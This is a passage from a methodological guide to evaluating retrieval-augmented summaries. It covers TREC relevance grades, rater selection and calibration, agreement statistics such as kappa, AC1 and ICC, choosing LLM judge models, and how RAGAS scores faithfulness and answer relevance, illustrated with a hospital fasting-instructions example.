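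This test doesn't need a reference answer, and Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts without consulting one or seeing models' responses. However, they designed it for question answering, and note that a request to summarise the reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca raises other issues, such as whether the reviews are for five-star hotels. They suggest a finer score as future work. For a longer summary, raters could apply the test to each part of the request and report the share of parts for which the context is sufficient. The fasting context would get two out of two even though one of the answers is out of date, so an expert would still have to note that.

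Raters should grade the context before they see the summary. Otherwise they may look for the passages the summary used and underrate those it left out. But a rater who has just read "fast for six hours" in an official manual may be more inclined to accept it when marking the summary's accuracy. If there are enough experts, one group should grade the context and another should mark accuracy.

### The TREC relevance grades

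TREC's grades for passages are the best-known ordered scales in this area, and many automated tools copy their wording. The definitions have changed over the years. The table compares those in *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) with those for the 2024 and 2025 tracks on retrieval-augmented generation. The 2024 definitions come from *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), and the 2025 definitions come from *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026).

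| Grade | Deep learning, 2022 | RAG, 2024 | RAG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (not used) | (not used) | Covers four or more parts of the request |
| 3 | Dedicated to the query, with the exact answer | Dedicated to the query, with a partial or complete answer | Covers two or three parts |
| 2 | Some answer, but unclear or buried in other material | A partial or complete answer, but unclear or buried | Covers one part |
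| 1 | Seems related but doesn't answer | Seems related but answers no part | General information only |
| 0 | Nothing to do with the query | Nothing to do with the query | Unrelated |

In 2022, a passage needed the exact answer to get a 3. In 2024, a partial answer was enough, and the difference between a 3 and a 2 depended on how clearly the passage presented it. A manual page that covered only the length of the fast and left out water would get a 3, while a leaflet that answered both parts of the question among directions to the car park would get a 2. These grades therefore don't measure whether a passage is complete.

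The 2025 track used requests of two or three sentences and allowed answers of up to 400 words, so its findings are more relevant to real summaries. The organisers used GPT-4.1 models to split each request into at most ten parts, and people then reviewed and edited the lists. One request, about sport's effects on society, had nine parts, including athletes' pay, inclusion and equipment. An essay on sport as a mirror of society covered one part and scored 2, while a passage on college sport covered about four parts and scored 4. Counting parts is easier than judging whether a passage is "highly relevant", but it doesn't suit short questions. The fasting question has only two parts, so no passage could score above 3.

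The judge models in the same track were also instructed to lower the grade by one level for some irrelevant material and by two for a lot. This rule again combines coverage and padding in one number, so a cluttered passage that covers four parts gets a 2, the same grade as a clean passage that covers one.

Raters can differ in strictness even when each grade is clearly described. In 2024, human assessors graded passages for 27 questions. On average, they graded 332 passages per question and gave 84 of them a 2 or a 3. GPT-4o, using the same descriptions, gave those grades to 110.

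### Do relevant passages lead to better answers?

Good context is linked to good summaries, but the link is weak for individual questions and weakest for long reports. Rating the passages therefore can't replace rating the summaries.

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, took 97 questions for which TREC assessors had already graded passages. They had a small model, Llama 3 8B, answer each question with and without retrieved passages, and measured the relative gain:

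$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with passages} - \text{score without}}{\text{score without}}$$

The researchers scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the closest passage that assessors had graded as relevant. Contexts containing only relevant passages raised the score by 10–17%, while those containing only irrelevant passages changed it by between −4% and +1%. For ordinary search results, the passages' relevance correlated positively but weakly with the gain in score, and the correlation shrank as the researchers added more passages. Some highly relevant contexts improved the score only a little, but the researchers found no large gains from contexts with low relevance. The method probably overstates the benefit of relevant passages, because a model that copies one of them into its answer will score well.

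Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked the answers against known correct ones instead. They call a passage useful to a model if the model answers correctly with it and incorrectly without it. On two of their three main sets of factual questions, only about half of the passages that people had marked as containing the answer met this definition. With the other passages, the model either could already answer correctly without the passage or failed to use it.

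The passages people chose were still useful. On real Google queries, Llama 3.1 8B answered 36% correctly with no passages, 58% with the top twenty search results and 70% with only the chosen passages. With the chosen passages and the twenty search results together, it scored 61%. The answer was available in both of the last two cases, so the extra results seem to have lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. That supports rating how much of the context is irrelevant as well as whether the answer is there. Usefulness in this sense also depends on the model, so a team has to measure it again after switching models, whereas human relevance grades remain valid.

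These were short factual answers from small models. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts in *Beyond Relevance*, using 19 requests for reports and 55 shorter questions. They ran 15 search set-ups with several systems that write reports or answers, and measured the share of important facts that each text included with a suitable citation. Human assessors listed the facts, and a language model checked each text for them. The researchers compared this share with two scores for the search results. The first, nDCG, adds up the passages' relevance grades, with less weight for passages lower in the ranking, and divides by the total for the best possible order. The second, α-nDCG, gives credit for the facts in each passage, with less credit for repeated facts.

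| Correlation with the facts covered, per request | Relevance (nDCG) | Facts without repetition (α-nDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Report requests | −0.02 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.56 |
| Shorter questions | 0.29 to 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.44 |

For reports, relevance grades were almost no help in predicting how complete the text would be, even though assessors had graded each document by how useful it would be for writing the report. A likely reason is that they graded documents one at a time, and ten excellent documents can all make the same point. Most systems also wrote their own extra search queries, so the graded results were not exactly what the model read. But the gap was just as clear in the simplest system, which used only the original request (0.14 for relevance and 0.56 for facts).

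When scores were averaged over all requests, search set-ups with higher relevance did produce more complete reports for that simplest system, with a correlation of 0.85, slightly above the 0.81 for facts. For a system that searched repeatedly to fill gaps, the correlation with relevance was only 0.23. Relevance grades can therefore help a team choose a search engine for a simple system, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular report is complete. To judge that, raters should check the whole context against a list of the parts or facts it needs to cover.

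### Averaging ordered ratings

A rater who gives one summary a 3 and another a 4 has put them in order. Whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5 is a separate question, and a mean assumes that it is. Suppose three systems each write 20 summaries and receive these coverage ratings:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 4.0 | 4 |
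| System B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 4 |
| System C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 4.2 | 5 |

The counts of each rating show differences between the systems that the mean and median do not. System C has the highest mean and median, yet it gives one patient in five no answer. A and B tie on both measures, but A always addresses the whole question, a little vaguely, while B leaves out part of it half the time.

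The tie between A and B also depends on the spacing between grades. If leaving out part of the answer deserves a larger penalty than the scale gives it, the hospital might count a 3 as 2 points, which lowers B's mean to 3.5. If vague answers are nearly as bad as partial ones, it might count a 4 as 3.5 points, which lowers A's mean to 3.5 instead. Both choices keep the grades in the same order.

Some comparisons don't depend on the spacing. If a rating of *k* is worth *v*ₖ points, the mean is

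$$v_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{5} (v_k - v_{k-1}) \times (\text{share of summaries rated } k \text{ or higher})$$

Every step *v*ₖ − *v*ₖ₋₁ is positive, so one system has a higher mean than another, whatever the spacing, if its share of summaries at or above each grade is at least as large and is larger for at least one grade. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because A has more summaries at 4 or above and B has more at 5.

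Statisticians disagree about how much it matters when researchers treat ordered ratings as evenly spaced numbers. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), whom Abeysinghe and Circi cite, conclude in their title that this leaves human evaluations "even more under-powered than you think", meaning too small to detect the differences they look for. Abeysinghe and Circi reported medians for ordered ratings.

Reporting only the median rating loses information. If most summaries score 5, the median is 5 whether the others score 4 or 1. In the 2024 TREC data, more than half of the passages got a 0, so the median was 0 even though a quarter contained some answer. A mean uses every rating, so it can show a small improvement that leaves the median unchanged. Averaging treats grades as numbers, but TREC already does this when it calculates nDCG, and tracks such as RAGTIME state how many points each label earns.

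A sensible compromise is for a study to publish the counts for every grade, give the mean along with the numbers assigned to the grades, and check whether its conclusion holds when those numbers are spaced differently. If two systems answered the same questions, the study can also count how often each one got the higher rating, which requires only the order of the grades. The coin-toss calculation for the five questions that separated the Mayo Clinic's systems also works here, with ties left out.

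### When nearly every summary gets the top mark

A scale has a ceiling effect when so many summaries get the top mark that it can no longer distinguish good summaries from better ones. On the Mayo Clinic's relevance index, the two best systems averaged about 2.9 out of 3, so roughly nine in ten ratings must have been full marks. This left very little room for the scale to show any difference between the two systems.

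Ceiling effects also distort comparisons with automated metrics. If 48 of 50 summaries get the top rating of 5, the correlation between the experts' ratings and an automated score depends almost entirely on the other two summaries. A low correlation might mean that the metric is poor, or only that the experts' ratings hardly varied.

A short trial with a few dozen summaries will usually reveal the problem before the main study. Renumbering the scale to run from 1 to 10 won't help unless raters can describe the new points. The team could split the top grade, for instance by reserving a 5 for summaries that also explain what to do if the patient has already eaten. It could also add harder questions or have raters choose the better of two summaries.

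Sometimes all top ratings are the result the team wanted. If the hospital only needs to know whether summaries address the whole question, and all 50 get a 5, it can report the share of top marks with a Wilson interval, here 93% to 100%. The same ratings would not help it choose between that system and another whose summaries also all got a 5.

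## Choosing the experts, running the session and measuring their agreement

When all 50 summaries get the top rating, they may be excellent, or the raters may have missed their flaws. The ratings alone don't show which. To judge how reliable they are, a reader needs to know who the raters were, how they worked and how often they agreed.

### Who counts as an expert

For rating accuracy, an expert is someone who knows the current facts that the summaries are about. A department's junior radiographer is therefore a better choice than a senior radiologist from another hospital who knows more about scans but doesn't know that the department has cut the fasting time to four hours. Rating the other qualities takes different knowledge, and some of them don't need a specialist.

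| Quality | Suitable rater for the fasting summary | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A radiographer who works in the department now | Question, summary, current rules |
| Faithfulness | A careful reader who understands the terms | Summary, retrieved passages |
| Answer relevance | A patient, or someone who often answers patients' questions | Question, summary |
| Context relevance | Someone who knows what a full answer requires | Question, retrieved passages |

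An expert and a novice can differ widely on accuracy. In Abeysinghe and Circi's evaluation of EdTalk, the expert had worked with the education reports for more than two years, while the novice had only some experience of them. On questions that asked for a fact from the reports, the expert's median rating for correctness was 2 out of 5 and the novice's was 5. Across all 40 questions, Krippendorff's alpha for correctness was only 0.12. With one rater of each kind, some of the gap may come from personal habits. Averaging the two medians would still have hidden the expert's low rating behind a score of 3.5.

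Experts also need a way to say that a question is outside their knowledge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked language models' answers to questions from medical students' flashcards, choosing "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Without that option, they would have had to guess, and nobody could have told the guesses from the judgements. Studies that offer this option should report how often raters used it, because agreement figures then cover only the answers that raters felt able to mark.

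### How many raters per summary

If three raters each independently miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time, a majority vote will miss it about 10% of the time. The vote doesn't help if all three learned the six-hour rule and none has heard that it changed. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while sharing the same biases. A panel of radiographers should therefore include someone who helps maintain the department's rules.

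Abeysinghe and Circi cite advice to use at least four experts, or 10 to 60 of the intended users if the system is for non-experts. Few teams can afford four experts for every summary. Philipp and colleagues used fewer for most of their 3,800 questions, each of which had five answers. All ten of their physicians rated the answers to the same 200 questions, which gave a good estimate of how closely they agreed. For each of the other 3,600, two physicians rated the answers, and a third was added if they had not settled every one. The first two left about 15% of these answers unsettled, and adding the third settled 92% of those.

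A hospital with three radiographers and 200 summaries could copy this on a small scale. All three would rate 50 of the summaries, and two would rate each of the other 150. The remaining radiographer would rate only those on which the two disagreed. That takes 450 ratings plus one for each disagreement, compared with 600 if everyone rated everything.

### Instructions and a pilot round

Raters should work from written instructions with the marking rules, a description of every point on each scale, and some borderline examples with the right mark and the reason for it. A pilot round shows whether raters interpret those instructions in the same way. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), raters scored six practice vignettes (short descriptions of invented patients) and discussed every disagreement with one another and the researchers before rating 330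 others in the main session. Leaving the practice vignettes out of the results was important because the raters had already settled their differences over them.

The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study had detailed guidelines but no discussion or calibration, so their agreement reflects the effect of written rules alone. Discussion tends to make raters more consistent, but it can also spread a mistake. If the most senior radiographer insists on six hours during the pilot, the others may adopt the wrong rule and apply it consistently. Someone should check the pilot's decisions against current sources, revise the instructions, and then leave them unchanged for the main session.

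James cites research in which tight deadlines led to superficial judgements and long sessions without breaks made ratings more variable. Paying per item encourages raters to hurry, so an hourly rate is better.

### What raters should see

Raters should not know which system wrote a summary or how an automated metric or other raters scored it. They should see the summaries in random order, so that becoming stricter or more tired during the session affects their ratings of every system about equally.

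Layout can reveal a system's identity even when its name is hidden. For this reason, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) put long reports from six systems into the same format before comparing them. The raters ranked one system, Elicit, fifth, while the automated score ranked it second. The researchers suspect that reformatting made Elicit's reports less readable. Before rating begins, someone should compare a few reformatted texts with the originals.

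Whether to show raters the reference answer is a harder choice. Philipp and colleagues and *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) both showed it as guidance. The latter also let raters discard unclear or invalid questions. A reference answer saves time and helps raters apply the same standard. But if it is out of date, all the raters may pass the same error, and their agreement will reflect the text they all read. Abeysinghe and Circi let raters consult the source reports but withheld the reference answers. Raters can also mark each summary from their own knowledge, then see the reference and change the mark if they can give a reason. Researchers can then report how many marks changed after raters saw the reference.

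People who wrote the questions should not normally rate the summaries. They often know which document holds the answer and may have written the reference answer themselves, so they tend to look for the answer they had in mind. For EdTalk, one person wrote the questions, two others wrote reference answers, and another two rated the replies. The argument for having question writers rate is that nobody knows better what a question was meant to find out, and Hwang and colleagues deliberately had them do so in part of their study.

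### How expertise and the rating task change agreement with a metric

The six systems in that study search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations, so the findings apply to much longer texts than most research on expert rating. The questions were about computer science. An automated benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, had Gemini 2.5 Flash score each report on four measures and averaged them:

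- answer recall, the share of the expected points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of its paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of its citations that support the claims they accompany
- citation recall, the share of its claims that the citations fully support

Hwang and colleagues collected expert judgements in two ways. In the simpler task, an expert read three reports on the same question and ranked them by overall preference, which took 45 to 50 minutes. In the longer task, the expert flagged irrelevant paragraphs, rated coverage on a 5-point scale and checked the citations for five to eight central claims before ranking the reports. This took about 90 minutes, so 50 questions would need 75 hours of expert time even with one rater per question.

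The researchers also varied how well the experts knew the subject. Four "near experts" each chose five existing questions close to their own field. Five "deep experts", including those four, each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and rated the reports that answered them.

The table gives the share of report pairs on which the expert's judgement and the automated score agreed on which report was better or that the two were tied. The "preference" columns compare each score with the expert's overall ranking, and the "same quality" columns compare it with the expert's rating of the quality the score is meant to measure.

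| Automated score | Near experts, preference | Near experts, same quality | Deep experts, preference | Deep experts, same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

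How often the automated answer recall score agreed with experts depended on what they were asked to judge. The score looked useless when compared with their overall preferences, but it agreed with their coverage ratings about 60% of the time. Experts also preferred reports for different reasons. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to citations. Because an overall preference combines these qualities, a team that wants to test a metric for one quality should ask experts about that quality.

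Experts also need to judge the same material that the metric scores. The more specific task barely improved agreement on citation precision, perhaps because experts chose which claims to check and the metric often scored others. In a follow-up, 15 researchers judged 80 claims that the metric had also scored. They agreed with it on 75% of the citations, and on whether a claim was fully supported 69% of the time. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because chance agreement is higher on yes/no decisions like these than when ties are possible. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the metric counted the claim as fully supported and the researcher did not.

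The evidence about depth of expertise is weaker. Compared with near experts, deep experts agreed less with the average score and more with the relevance score. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge model, the language model that does the automated scoring, resembles a near expert more than a deep one. But the comparison used 60 pairs for near experts and 75 for deep experts, and gaps of 8 and 11 points could easily arise by chance. The two groups also rated different questions, and the researchers had to replace Elicit with another system for the deep experts.

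A second follow-up offers some support. Experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the metric had disagreed about relevance, and saw the model's reasoning when it was available. Near and deep experts each insisted on their original judgement only 15–17% of the time. Near experts were more likely to switch to the metric's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion. The researchers recommend deep experts for qualities that require detailed knowledge, and near experts when a metric is meant to stand in for a general reader.

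In the largest part of the study, two experts ranked each of 200 sets of reports by preference. The metric agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, slightly below the 55.0% on which the experts agreed with each other. A metric's agreement with experts means little unless the study also measures how often the experts agree with each other.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of summaries to which two raters give the same mark. As the Visa comparison showed, some of it is due to chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

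$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a book chapter by the statistician Kilem Gwet, works through an example with two raters, 100 items and two categories. The raters agree on 35 items in the first category and 40 in the second, so *p*ₒ is 0.75. One rater uses the first category for 55% of items and the other for 40%. If their ratings were independent, both would choose the first category with probability 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 and the second with probability 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27. Chance agreement is therefore 0.49, and kappa is 0.26 / 0.51, or about 0.51, which means the raters achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

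For three or more raters, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each summary. With three raters, a unanimous mark scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. The average over all summaries is *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ is the sum of the squared shares of each mark. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every summary, so Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice if some are missing. Alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

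### Why 95% agreement can give a kappa of 0.26

Suppose two radiographers mark 100 summaries, nearly all of them good:

| | Second rater: correct | Second rater: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater: correct** | 94 | 3 |
| **First rater: incorrect** | 2 | 1 |

Raw agreement is 0.95. The first rater marks 97% of the summaries correct and the second 96%, so chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.932. The raters exceed chance by 0.018 out of a possible 0.068, which gives a kappa of about 0.26.

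Gwet proposed a different coefficient, AC1, for cases like this. It uses the same formula as kappa with another value for chance agreement, which Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give as

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where *K* is the number of categories and *π*ₖ is the average share of marks in category *k*. The two radiographers mark 96.5% of summaries correct on average, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.965 × 0.035 = 0.068. AC1 is then (0.95 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068), or about 0.95.

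The coefficients differ so much because they define chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa assumes that raters could have assigned all their marks at random in the observed proportions, in which case two people who each choose "correct" 96 or 97 times in 100 would nearly always agree. Gwet's AC1 counts an agreement as chance only when a rater was guessing, and its formula treats guesses as rare when almost every summary gets the same mark. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) stresses that nobody can observe chance agreement separately, because it always depends on a model of how raters behave. It also cites research showing that AC1 and kappa estimate different things, so the AC1 of 0.95 is not a corrected version of the kappa of 0.26.

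Neither figure shows whether the radiographers can spot errors. They agreed on only one of the six summaries that either of them marked incorrect. Some of the 94 that both passed may contain errors, such as an outdated fasting time.

If the first rater had ticked "correct" 100 times without reading anything, while the second still marked four summaries incorrect, raw agreement and AC1 would both rise to 0.96 and kappa would fall to 0. Kappa is the better measure in this case, but it is very unstable when errors are rare. With the original ratings, kappa would have been 0.48 if the pair had agreed on one more incorrect summary, and −0.03 if the second rater had passed the one they both failed.

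*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used social media comments to study harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for sets of items where one rater gave every item the same mark. The paper attributes this to the skew in the marks and takes the high raw agreement and AC1 as signs of strong reliability. High values on these two measures mean that the raters usually gave the same mark, but a rater who never used the other mark has not shown that they can recognise when it applies.

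Zec and colleagues had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether individuals or whole communities had been randomised. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The low kappa reflected a real failure to agree on the rarer category, community trials. One rater found none, the others found four and six, and the published counts imply that those two had only one trial in common. Zec and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it might always be appropriate to use AC1.

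To test directly whether raters can spot errors, the team could mix in 20 summaries with planted errors, such as a wrong fasting time, and report how many each rater catches. It should leave these summaries out of the system's accuracy figure. Twenty is enough for a rough estimate, since a rater who catches 19 has a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 99%.

Verbal labels for agreement add to the confusion. On Landis and Koch's popular scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and those above 0.80 are "almost perfect", so the same 100 pairs of marks would get either label depending on the coefficient. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, say the labels are inappropriate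 for AC1.

### Agreement on ordered scales

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 for the same summary as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of summaries that the first rater graded *i* and the second graded *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the penalty for that disagreement. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the grades, so a 1 against a 5 counts four times as much as a 4 against a 5. Quadratic weights square the distance, so the same disagreement counts sixteen times as much. Studies need to report which weights they used, since the choice can change the result considerably.

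AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving the same kind of partial credit. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* used AC1 for yes/no items and AC2 with quadratic weights for ordered ones. Both weighting schemes treat the grades as evenly spaced, as a mean rating does.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes another approach. It divides the variation in ratings into real differences between summaries (σ²ₛ), differences in how strict the raters are (σ²ᵣ), and whatever remains (σ²ₑ). One common version is

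$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

This version measures absolute agreement. Leaving out σ²ᵣ gives the version for consistency, which doesn't count one rater's greater strictness as disagreement. Geijer and colleagues list four questions that decide which version a study needs:

1. Did the same raters score everything?
2. Do they represent a larger group of possible raters?
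3. Will the study use one person's rating or the average of several?
4. Does absolute agreement matter, or only consistency?

The answer to the third question can change the ICC a great deal. Averaging over *k* raters divides σ²ᵣ and σ²ₑ by *k*, so if a single rating has an ICC of 0.50, the average of three has an ICC of 0.75. A study that reports 0.75 for the average of its three raters has not shown that any one of them would be reliable enough alone. Geijer and colleagues also cite advice to have at least 30 varied items and three raters before using an ICC.

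### A perfect correlation without agreement

Studies sometimes report a correlation as if it measured agreement. Suppose two radiographers rate four summaries for coverage, and the second always gives one point less:

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Summary 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Pearson's correlation depends only on how far each rating is from that rater's mean. The two raters' means are 3.5 and 2.5, and each rater's ratings differ from their mean by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the correlation is 1. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are also 1, because they use only the order of the summaries, which is the same for both raters.

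Yet the raters never give the same grade, so raw agreement is 0. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77, and weighted kappa with quadratic weights is 0.71. The ICC for consistency is 1, as are the correlations. If the hospital accepts summaries graded 4 or above, the first rater passes two and the second passes one. A correlation is enough if the hospital only wants to rank summaries, but it can't show whether two raters, or a rater and a metric, would make the same decisions.

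### Which statistics help to choose a judge model

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, faced this choice at Bloomberg Law, a legal research service, where they wanted a judge model to evaluate two retrieval-augmented systems on 117 legal queries. They compared six candidate models with human raters on search relevance, graded from 1 to 4, using seven agreement statistics. The table shows five of the statistics.

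| Judge model | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2, quadratic | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

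These models are long out of date, but their results still show how the statistics differ. GPT-4o came first on all seven statistics, but second place depended on which one was used. By Spearman's correlation it went to Llama 2, which gave the same grade as the humans only 26% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve with four grades. Llama 2 evidently put passages in a sensible order but used the grades differently from the humans. It might have been good enough to rank search results, but not to decide which passages deserved a 3 or better.

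Pradhan and colleagues recommend reporting AC2 together with a rank correlation, and warn that Krippendorff's alpha can be misleading when most ratings fall in one category. Reporting separate statistics for agreement and order is good advice, because a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. The study gives less support for choosing AC2 over alpha. It compares judges only on search relevance, although its most skewed ratings were for hallucinations. The appendix also attributes AC2's stability to a denominator that shrinks as ratings become more skewed, but the denominators of kappa and alpha do this, while AC2's approaches 1. As with the two radiographers, AC2 could be very high for a judge that never reports a hallucination. A team choosing a judge to find rare errors should also measure what share of known errors it catches.

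A judge model's agreement with experts should also be compared with human agreement measured the same way. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the average kappa between two physicians was 0.61. It rose to 0.71 when the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. The best judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 against the physicians' majority, about level with a single physician's 0.71. Comparing it with 0.61 would wrongly suggest that the model was more reliable than a physician.

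### Settling disagreements

Researchers should calculate the experts' agreement before anyone discusses the marks, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* did, because agreement calculated afterwards measures how well the discussion resolved their differences.

A majority vote is the quickest way to settle a disagreement, but it overrules a lone rater who knows something the others don't. Discussion lets that rater explain, but Geijer and colleagues warn that the more experienced rater may have undue influence when a group scores by consensus. It is safer to have raters write down their reasons, and have someone who doesn't know which system wrote the summary check those reasons against a current source. If the source settles the matter, its answer should override even a majority. Otherwise, the team can use the majority's mark and record that the summary was disputed.

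On ordered scales, a one-point difference rarely needs discussion, and the study can use the average or median rating. A gap of two or more points often means someone misread the summary or the scale. Some gaps will remain because the summary is ambiguous. In those cases, James recommends reporting the spread of ratings as well as a single final score.

Removing a rater who often disagrees with the others is risky. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* measured agreement on a set of control items and then dropped one outlier. That is reasonable if the rater was careless, but a rater may also disagree because they know something the others don't, like the only radiographer who knew about the four-hour rule. The team should set the criterion for removal in advance, base it on items with known answers, and report the results with and without the removed rater.

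### What to publish

A study should publish the instructions it gave raters, their qualifications, their connection to the system, and what they could see. It should also report how many people rated each summary, how often they abstained, and how the team settled disagreements. For each quality rated, it should give both raw and chance-corrected agreement, and specify the exact version of the chance-corrected statistic and any weights used.

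Each agreement figure should also have a confidence interval. Gwet shows in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss' Generalized Kappa* that a formula built into widely used software, including SPSS, is invalid for this purpose. Philipp and colleagues used a bootstrap instead. They drew 200 questions at random from their shared set of 200, allowing repeats, and recalculated agreement. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

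The choice of systems affects agreement too. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at the two systems furthest apart in quality, their experts agreed on 73% of pairs. For two of the best systems, which were close in quality, the experts agreed on 55%. A study with higher agreement therefore did not necessarily have better raters, because the systems it compared may have differed more in quality.

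Ideally, a study also publishes every mark, without the raters' names, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer. If privacy rules prevent that, it can publish a four-cell table of counts like the one for the two radiographers. That table shows that the raters agreed on only one incorrect summary, which readers could not tell from either 0.95 or 0.26.

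## How RAGAS and similar tools compute their scores

For most RAGAS scores, a judge model gives yes/no marks, much like the radiographers', to individual statements or passages, and simple arithmetic turns the marks into a number between 0 and 1. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know which texts the judge compared.

In a 2023 paper, Es and colleagues defined three metrics that need no reference answer: faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance. The developers of the Ragas toolkit later added context precision, context recall, factual correctness and many others.

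### Faithfulness

RAGAS calculates faithfulness in two steps. The judge model first receives the question and the summary and writes one or more short statements for each sentence of the summary. It then receives those statements with the context, and gives a brief explanation and a yes/no verdict for each one. The score is

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

where |*S*| is the number of statements and |*V*| is the number that the judge marked as supported. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a page of the current documentation, keeps this formula, and lets users replace the judge in the second step with a small, free classifier from the company Vectara.

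The fasting summary scores 3/4 for faithfulness, and the wrong fasting time counts as one of the supported statements. If the model had written the correct time, four hours, given the same passages, the score would have dropped to 2/4.

The score also depends on how the judge splits sentences. If it split the advice about water into two statements (you may drink water; stop two hours before the scan), the summary would score 4/5 with no change to its text. Every statement has the same weight, so the advice about earlier images counts as much as the fasting time. In a summary of forty statements, one invented drug dose would lower the score only to 0.975. For long summaries, a list of the unsupported statements is more useful than the score.

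Judges can also use knowledge that isn't in the passage. In one of the documentation's examples, the response gives the date of the first Super Bowl, while the passage mentions only the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game". The response scores 1.0, although the passage doesn't identify the two as the same event. That inference is harmless, but a judge that used background knowledge to accept that patients should bring earlier images might give the fasting summary 4/4.

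### Answer relevance

For answer relevance, RAGAS works backwards from the summary. The judge model receives the summary without the original question and writes questions that it would answer, three by default. An embedding model turns these questions and the original one into vectors, and RAGAS averages the cosine similarities:

$$AR = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i}{|\mathbf{q}|\,|\mathbf{g}_i|}$$

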